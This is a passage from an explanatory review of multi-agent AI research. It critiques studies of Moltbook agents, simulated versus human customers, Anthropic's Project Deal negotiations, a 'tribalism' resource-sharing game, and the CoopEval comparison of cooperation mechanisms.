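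It is also unclear how many independent owners there were, which matters because agents that one person set up in the same way are not independent observations. According to a security investigation cited by Li and by De Marzo and colleagues, about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 linked accounts on X, nearly all with a single agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the linked accounts had neither a picture nor a description.

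Researchers can avoid most of these problems by deploying the agents themselves, as Wilson and colleagues did. They then know each agent's instructions and that nobody dictated its posts, but they have a dozen agents to study instead of thousands.

### Simulated users and real ones

Developers often test an AI assistant by having a language model play the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much the results differ from those with human customers. They had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The assistant was always GPT-5.2.

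The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It completed more when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, and 77.8% with the most favourable ones. A developer who relied on those models would have missed about four in ten of the failures that occurred with people.

The simulated customers were too helpful. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. The simulated customers also tended to give all the relevant details at once. When something went wrong, they tended to change their approach, while people were more likely to complain.

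Zhou and colleagues combined measures of conversation, task success and customer ratings into a similarity score from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small trial, the researchers rewrote the prompt to make one model behave more like the people they had observed. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

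The human comparison has limits too. The participants were paid to act out a task, so they may have been more patient than customers with their own money at stake. The test's automatic score, which checks whether the company's records end up in the expected state, is also questionable, because participants considered 70.6% of the conversations scored as failures to be successful.

Language models often play every part in a multi-agent simulation, so unrealistic behaviour, such as being too polite and forthcoming, can affect both sides of each exchange. This matters less if the deployed agents will mostly deal with other companies' agents, which may behave the same way.

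Deployed agents may also interact with a mixture of people and other agents. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied a game in which mixed groups had to develop shared ways of describing things. Groups with a small proportion of agents agreed on conventions led by the people, and groups with a large proportion agreed on conventions led by the agents. At intermediate proportions, agreement broke down. Testing only all-human and all-agent groups would have missed this breakdown, because groups reach agreement at both ends of the range.

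### Agents that traded real goods

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy or sell, at what price and in what style. The agents then negotiated for a week without consulting the employees. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In the only binding one, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

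Two of the markets used only Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus sellers earned an average of $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are substantial, since the median price was $12. Employees did not seem to notice the difference, and rated deals by the two models as equally fair.

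Anthropic compares these results with two earlier studies. The stronger model's advantage agrees with work by Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) on model size and negotiation. But telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect in Project Deal, which seems to conflict with the finding by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents did.

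The second comparison is much weaker than the first. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the employees chose their own bargaining styles. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid an estimated $0.56 more, and the reported p-value of 0.778 implies a 95% interval from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more. Aggressive instructions could therefore have saved buyers as much as the better model did, so the field result does not contradict the earlier study.

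The price advantage also shows only the benefit of having a better agent than other people in the same market. When an Opus buyer paid less, the seller received less, so people could not all gain that benefit by upgrading.

### Recording a prediction before looking

Someone who compared Moltbook with earlier simulations today could cite its human-like statistics as a success or its lack of influence as a failure. A prediction recorded in advance removes that choice. The procedure has four steps:

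1. Record the prediction, including its direction, size and conditions, before collecting or examining the field data. Save the prompts and code that produced it.
2. Name the field measure and define it exactly. Three studies of early Moltbook reported reciprocity of 19.7%, 3.3% and 1.1%. They covered different periods, and Holtz counted replies to any content while Li counted only comments on posts. With that much choice, almost any prediction between 1% and 20% could find a supporting figure.
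3. State what result would refute the prediction, and what result would leave it undecided.
4. Make the comparison, with a simple forecast such as "nothing will change" as the baseline.

Suppose a simulated market predicts that buyers with the stronger model will pay $3 less for the same item. The researcher decides that the prediction fails if the whole 95% interval from the field data is below $1.50. Project Deal's estimate of $2.45 has an interval from roughly $0.50 to $4.40, so the prediction would pass, but so would a prediction of $1 or $4. About four times as much data would halve the interval's width and make the test considerably harder to pass.

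Changes to a platform's rules provide natural opportunities for such tests. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to identify six changes. On 5 February, the checklist's instruction to check the site changed from every few hours to every 30 minutes. The share of posts that received any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%, because the number of posts grew much faster than the number of comments. Researchers could not have predicted this by testing one agent at a time, but they might have if they had simulated many agents with the new file as soon as it appeared.

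Even then, researchers would need to check that the rule caused the change. On 8 February, Moltbook limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and their average number of first-day actions fell by 88%, from 32.9 to 4.0. But commenting collapsed across the whole platform a few days later, so something else may have contributed. Established agents are a useful comparison because the limits did not apply to them. If their activity fell by a similar proportion, the new rule was probably not the main cause of the drop among new agents.

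When a prediction fails, the researcher can remove one difference between the simulation and the deployment at a time and see which change brings the simulation closer to the field result. Such changes include replacing invented personas with files from real owners or adding uncooperative partners. The researcher must then test the revised simulation on a new prediction, such as the effect of the platform's next rule change.

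## Two studies judged from start to finish

Two papers from 2026 are good test cases for the whole procedure. One reports that "tribalism" emerges among AI agents competing for a limited resource. The other compares rules that could lead self-interested agents to cooperate. The main claims of both papers are about AI agents rather than people, so they don't need human data to support them.

### The tribalism study

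Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, imagine AI agents controlling devices that share a supply of electricity, bandwidth or computing power. On its strongest reading, the paper warns builders of such systems that agents that reason well individually may overload the shared supply more often than agents that decide by coin toss.

In each round, three or four agents decide whether to request one unit (Go) or hold back (Stay). They cannot communicate. The system can supply one or two units, depending on the run. If demand stays within capacity, agents that requested a unit gain a point and the others lose one. If demand exceeds capacity, the system overloads and the payoffs reverse. Each agent's prompt gives the number of players, the capacity and the demand in recent rounds, along with an instruction to maximise its own total score. Most agents also receive a one-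 or two-sentence persona, such as an optimist or someone who avoids crowds. In some runs, the program flips each decision with 15% probability.

The study covers 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, with 154 agents in all. With four agents and two units, groups of smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded the system in 53.8% of rounds. Groups of larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) did so in 72.5%. Four agents deciding by coin toss would do so in 31.25%.

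Personas had an even larger effect. In groups of three larger models sharing one unit, overload ranged from 25% when all three were cautious to 89% when all three were optimists.

A clustering algorithm sorted the 154 agents into the "tribes" by measures such as how often they requested a unit and how often they got one. The three tribes were "Opportunistic" (48.1% of agents, requesting in 84.5% of rounds on average), "Aggressive" (27.3%, requesting in 58.6%) and "Conservative" (24.7%, requesting in 20.0%).

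### Arthur's bar and the minority game

The game is a small version of a puzzle from *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994), based on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide independently whether to go to the bar, which is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. Any forecast that everyone shares will be wrong. If they all expect a quiet night, for example, they all go and the bar is packed.

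Arthur gave each simulated person several simple rules for forecasting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each person acted on whichever rule had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60 people. About 40% of the rules in use predicted attendance above that level and 60% predicted attendance below it, although the rules in each group kept changing.

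In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang generalised the puzzle into the minority game, as Arthur notes in *The El Farol Bar Problem*. An odd number of agents choose between two rooms, and those in the emptier room win. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* notes that the bar problem becomes this game when the capacity is half the population. The tribalism study's main comparison, with four agents and two units, is almost the same game, except that a two–two split counts as a win for the agents that made requests.

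Earlier research had already found groups of agents that behave alike in this game. In *Self-Organized Segregation within an Evolving Population* (1999), which shares an author with the tribalism study, Johnson, Hui and colleagues gave every agent the same prediction, based on what had happened after similar recent results. Each agent followed the prediction with its own probability p and changed p after losing too often. The population split into two groups, one that almost always followed the prediction and one that almost always did the opposite.

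A three-agent example shows why a split can reduce the agents' average loss. If all three toss coins, each loses half a point per round on average. If one always follows the prediction and two always oppose it, one wins and two lose every round, so the average loss falls to a third of a point.

Other parts of the result also have precedents. Duncan Whitehead predicted in a 2008 analysis, which Mori and Johnson cite, that agents learning by trial and error would split into those who keep going to the bar and those who keep staying away. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami had already placed 20 LLM agents around a simulated bar in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025). The agents formed groups and, according to the paper, behaved "more like humans" than like perfect problem-solvers.

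The LLM agents did worse than chance, which may be a new result. The rule-based agents of 1999 did better than coin tossing once they had split into groups. Some of the models may also have recognised the puzzle, since the optimist persona mentions a bar.

### Coin tossing and self-interest

Even well-calibrated random choice causes frequent overloads. Suppose ten agents share five units and each requests one with a probability of one half. The system overloads when six or more make a request, and the chance of that is

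(210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 386 / 1,024 = 37.7%

The numbers in brackets count the ways six, seven, eight, nine or ten of the agents can make a request. The same calculation for four agents and two units gives 5/16, or 31.25%, the figure Mori and Johnson use.

Coin tossing is a sensible baseline for an operator, because average demand equals capacity. But the agents were told to maximise their own scores, and coin tossing does not do that. If the other three agents toss coins, an agent that requests a unit wins half the time, while one that holds back wins only one time in eight, so it should request a unit in every round.

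An equilibrium baseline takes this incentive into account. If all four agents request with the same probability p, none can gain by changing its behaviour when making a request and holding back are equally likely to win:

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³

The solution is p ≈ 0.65, which produces an overload in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models' rate of 53.8% is slightly lower, and the larger models' 72.5% is higher. Much of the apparent failure may therefore come from the payoffs and the instruction rather than poor reasoning.

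There are other equilibria. If two agents always make a request and two never do, the system never overloads. If three always do and one never does, it overloads every round, yet no agent can gain by switching alone. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the safest strategy can differ from the one with the best payoff, and recommend testing both baselines.

The paper attributes the overloads to similar models reasoning alike and making requests at the same time. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the agents requested more than the system's two units per round on average. An overload requires at least three requests, so overloads in 72.5% of rounds imply an average demand of at least 3 × 0.725 = 2.175 units. Coordinating their timing better would not have removed that excess.

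In the groups with a single persona, the three agents' choices were nearly uncorrelated. These groups scored between 2.88 and 2.98 on a diversity measure where 3 means no correlation, compared with 2.80 for the coin-tossing control. The optimists overloaded the system mainly because each made requests often.

### Whether the clusters are tribes

Members of a tribe normally recognise each other or at least belong to the same group. These agents could not communicate and did not know who the other players were. The clusters also pool agents from separate runs, so most members of a "tribe" never played together. The algorithm produced three clusters because the researchers set the number at three.

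The personas probably explain much of the sorting. Of the agents told to be cautious, 58% ended up in the Conservative cluster, and 73% of the optimists ended up in the Opportunistic one. The decision flips also matter. An agent that chose Go every time would make a request in 85% of rounds after the flips, almost exactly the Opportunistic average of 84.5%, so this largest "tribe" may consist mostly of agents that nearly always chose Go.

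Two of the published results also seem inconsistent. In the four-agent runs with larger models, the algorithm put 19 of 20 agents in the Aggressive cluster. That cluster's 42 members contributed to an overload in 20.6% of rounds on average. But if the system overloaded in 72.5% of rounds, its four agents must have contributed in at least 54% of rounds on average. Nineteen such agents would bring the cluster's average to at least 23.5%, even if the other 23 members never contributed to an overload. If both results come from the same runs, at least one is wrong.

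The twenty agents also came from only five runs, and the paper gives no error bars for the comparison between larger and smaller models. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the two sets of runs may have differed in their personas and use of random flips. Two of the three smaller models were also much older than most of the larger ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size or intelligence.

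A follow-up, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), has many more runs but does not fill this gap. It used seven agents running very small models, with 20 runs of 500 rounds for each capacity. When there were units for fewer than about half the agents, independent coin-tossers had the fewest overloads. Each model only forecast demand, and a program turned the forecast into a decision. The program also contained the rules for forming tribes, and Johnson leaves open whether agents would form tribes on their own.

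| Check | Tribalism study |
|---|---|
| Claim | More capable agents overload a shared resource more often because they form tribes |
| Target | AI agents that control infrastructure |
| Earlier result | Arthur's bar problem; opposing groups in the minority game |
| Baseline | Coin tossing (31.25% overload), but not self-interested play (about 57%) |
| Runs | 43, divided among many different set-ups |
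| Perturbations | Persona, model size and type of randomness, often changed together |
| Scenarios | One game with three or four agents and no communication |
| Supported conclusion | Several models told to maximise their own scores requested too much in this game, and their personas strongly affected how often the system overloaded |

The supported conclusion is still useful to operators, who might not expect an "optimistic" persona to affect the electricity supply. It does not show that smarter agents are generally more dangerous, or that agents controlling real infrastructure will form tribes. Real systems may have queues, prices or reserved slots, and their operators can tell agents to avoid overloads instead of maximising their own scores.

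The cheapest way to strengthen the study would be to test whether interaction creates the three types. Researchers could run 20 games with four agents that all have the neutral prompt, then 20 more in which each agent sees the demand history from an earlier game instead of the current one, so the agents cannot influence each other. If the same types appear in both sets, interaction did not create them. With 100 rounds per game, the two sets would take 16,000 short model calls in total.

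Changing the penalty would be a useful second test. *Self-Segregation vs. Clustering in the Evolutionary Minority Game* reports that rule-based agents stop splitting into opposing groups when losses are large enough relative to gains. Burgos, Ceva and Perazzo, in *Comment on "Self-Segregation versus Clustering in the Evolutionary Minority Game"*, found that the resulting clustering of undecided agents is much weaker than the split.

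### CoopEval

The designer of a marketplace for AI agents cannot control what each agent's owner wants, but can choose the rules under which the agents interact. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of rules, called cooperation mechanisms. Earlier studies usually tested one mechanism in one or two games. The paper's main strength is that it tests all four mechanisms with the same models and games.

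The agents play four social dilemmas: a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, a trust game and a traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If they name the same number, each receives that many points. If the numbers differ, both receive the lower one, but the player who named it gains 2 extra points and the other loses 2.

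The six contestants are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. All are told to maximise their own points.

### How each mechanism can sustain cooperation

In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Each mechanism changes that calculation in a different way.

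Under **repetition**, the same players stay together, and each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another. Suppose both cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. Cooperating throughout earns an expected 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points. Defecting at once earns 3 points, then 1 in each later round, an expected total of 3 + 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 7. Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting at once whenever the chance of another round is at least 50%.

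Under **Reputation**, each player meets new partners every round and sees a record of their past behaviour. The proof uses a rule under which every player starts as "good" and loses that label by defecting on a good partner. Others then defect on that player. To apply the rule, players need to know whether a partner's earlier defection was against a good player or was punishment for a bad one. The Reputation+ version therefore includes the histories of a partner's former partners, which the simpler Reputation− leaves out.

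**Mediation** lets each player hand their decision to a program whose plan is public. A good plan is for the program to cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. If the other player delegates, a player earns 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing.

**Contracts** change the payoffs through payments between players. Suppose each player that cooperates receives 2 points from the other. Two cooperators still earn 2 each, because their payments cancel out. A player that defects against a cooperator now gets 3 − 2 = 1, and the cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2. Cooperating therefore earns more points whatever the other player does.

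For mediation and contracts, the agents each propose a plan, then vote on the proposals. They can still refuse to delegate to the winning mediator, and a contract takes effect only if every agent signs it.

Tewolde and colleagues combine these arguments in one theorem. It applies to any game with an outcome that every player prefers to one of the game's equilibria. Under each mechanism, the players can achieve the payoffs of the better outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain at any point in the game by changing only its own strategy. For repetition and Reputation+, the chance of another round must be high enough.

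The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, and constant defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. In the experiments, agents also saw only the last three rounds, a case for which the paper proves a weaker form of stability. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one defection gains 1 point, but three rounds of punishment lose the defector an expected 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 ≈ 1.95 points, so agents still have an incentive to cooperate.

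### Results by mechanism and model

The paper rescales payoffs so that 0 is what players earn when everyone defects and 1 is what they earn when everyone cooperates.

| Average payoff | All models | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini, reasoning | Gemini, no reasoning | Qwen | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
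| Reputation− | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Reputation+ | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.78 | 0.45 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models almost always defected, as theory predicts for agents told to maximise their own points. This is little evidence of how the models behave under other instructions. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in three of the games, and the others exploited it.

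Scores above 1 are possible because contracts move points between players. In the public-goods game with contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 points before rescaling, while Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point everyone gets when nobody contributes. Claude's standard error was 0.62, so a few bad deals may explain the difference. But the result shows that a mechanism can raise the group's total while leaving some members worse off. Tewolde recommends in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that future tests also examine who gains and who loses.

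The researchers also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. The calculation starts with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly increases the share of those with higher measured payoffs, but the agents themselves do not learn. Average payoffs rose to at least 0.99 with repetition, mediation and contracts, and fell to 0.02 without a mechanism. This suggests that cooperative models can win this particular contest, but it does not test whether a new model designed to exploit them would do better.

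### What theory predicted and what the experiment added

Theory had already predicted that players would defect without a mechanism and could cooperate with one. It also gives some reason to expect contracts to do well, because once everyone has signed a suitable contract, cooperating is the best choice whatever the others do. Repetition works only if players expect their partners to reciprocate.

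The theorem could not predict whether the models would write workable contracts, vote for them and then act on them, but most did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever others did, compared with 94% in the public-goods game. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a mediator even when delegating was in their interest.

The experiment also produced results that theory would not predict. Reputation+ contains the information that the proof requires, yet agents did worse with it than with the simpler Reputation−. With Reputation−, average payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose from 1.32 to 1.54 as the chance of another round fell from 90% to 70%, although a shorter future should weaken the reason to cooperate. Tewolde suggests that agents may find contracts easier to understand than long histories of other agents' behaviour.

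### How far the ranking of mechanisms holds

CoopEval repeats each combination of mechanism, game and models three times. Tewolde and colleagues accept that this may be too few to draw conclusions about individual combinations, and they rely on averages across more than 50,000 decisions. Averaging makes the results more precise for the four games tested, but it doesn't establish whether they hold for other games.

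| Average payoff, all models | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Reputation− | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Reputation+ | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Contracts' lead over mediation comes almost entirely from the public-goods game. If we treat the four games as a sample of social dilemmas, that lead is 0.11 with a 95% margin of ±0.32, and the lead over repetition is 0.21 ± 0.46, so neither is distinguishable from zero. The lead over Reputation− is 0.48 ± 0.44, which is only just distinguishable from zero.

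The order almost reverses in the Stag Hunt, which the researchers included as a check. Full cooperation has a payoff of 5, and agents averaged 4.96 with Reputation− and 4.89 with Reputation+, but only 4.33 with contracts, the lowest of any mechanism. The Stag Hunt is a coordination problem rather than a strict dilemma, but a platform designer may not know in advance which kind of problem the agents will face.

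Results for individual models are even less stable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Reputation+, Gemini without reasoning had the lowest payoff of the six models (1.09) when agents saw the last three rounds, but the highest when they saw the last two (1.89) or four (1.80). There is no obvious reason why three rounds of history would be uniquely bad for one model. More likely, three repetitions are too few to capture how much these games vary, since one early defection can affect many later encounters.

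The researchers varied the amount of history and the chance of another round only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they report no tests of alternative wording. They did replace the action names with labels such as "A0", but this did not hide the game. One published transcript contains the sentence "This is a classic Prisoner's Dilemma."

| Check | CoopEval |
|---|---|
| Claim | Contracts and mediation sustain cooperation among self-interested agents better than repetition or reputation |
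| Target | Platforms where AI agents with different owners meet |
| Earlier result | Proofs that each mechanism can sustain cooperation; experiments on single mechanisms |
| Baseline | No mechanism and full cooperation, but no ready-made contracts or mediators |
| Runs | Three per combination |
| Perturbations | Length of history and chance of another round, in one game; no changes of wording |
| Scenarios | Four dilemmas and a Stag Hunt |
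| Supported conclusion | Contracts, mediation and repetition all greatly increased cooperation among these models, and these versions of reputation helped less than contracts; the order of the top three is uncertain |

The conclusion is limited to these versions of the mechanisms, as Tewolde also emphasises. It applies only to platforms that can enforce payments or provide a trusted mediator, because CoopEval's program did both automatically.

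The easiest way to strengthen the comparison would be to give reputation a fairer test. The program could apply the labelling rule from the proof and add one line to the prompt showing whether each partner is in good standing. If cooperation then rose to the level seen with repetition, the agents probably had trouble interpreting the histories. If it did not, they may tend not to base their choices on how a partner treated others. A Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with two agents per model and 15 rounds takes 180 decisions, so ten tournaments with the label and ten without would take 3,600, about 7% of the number in the original study.
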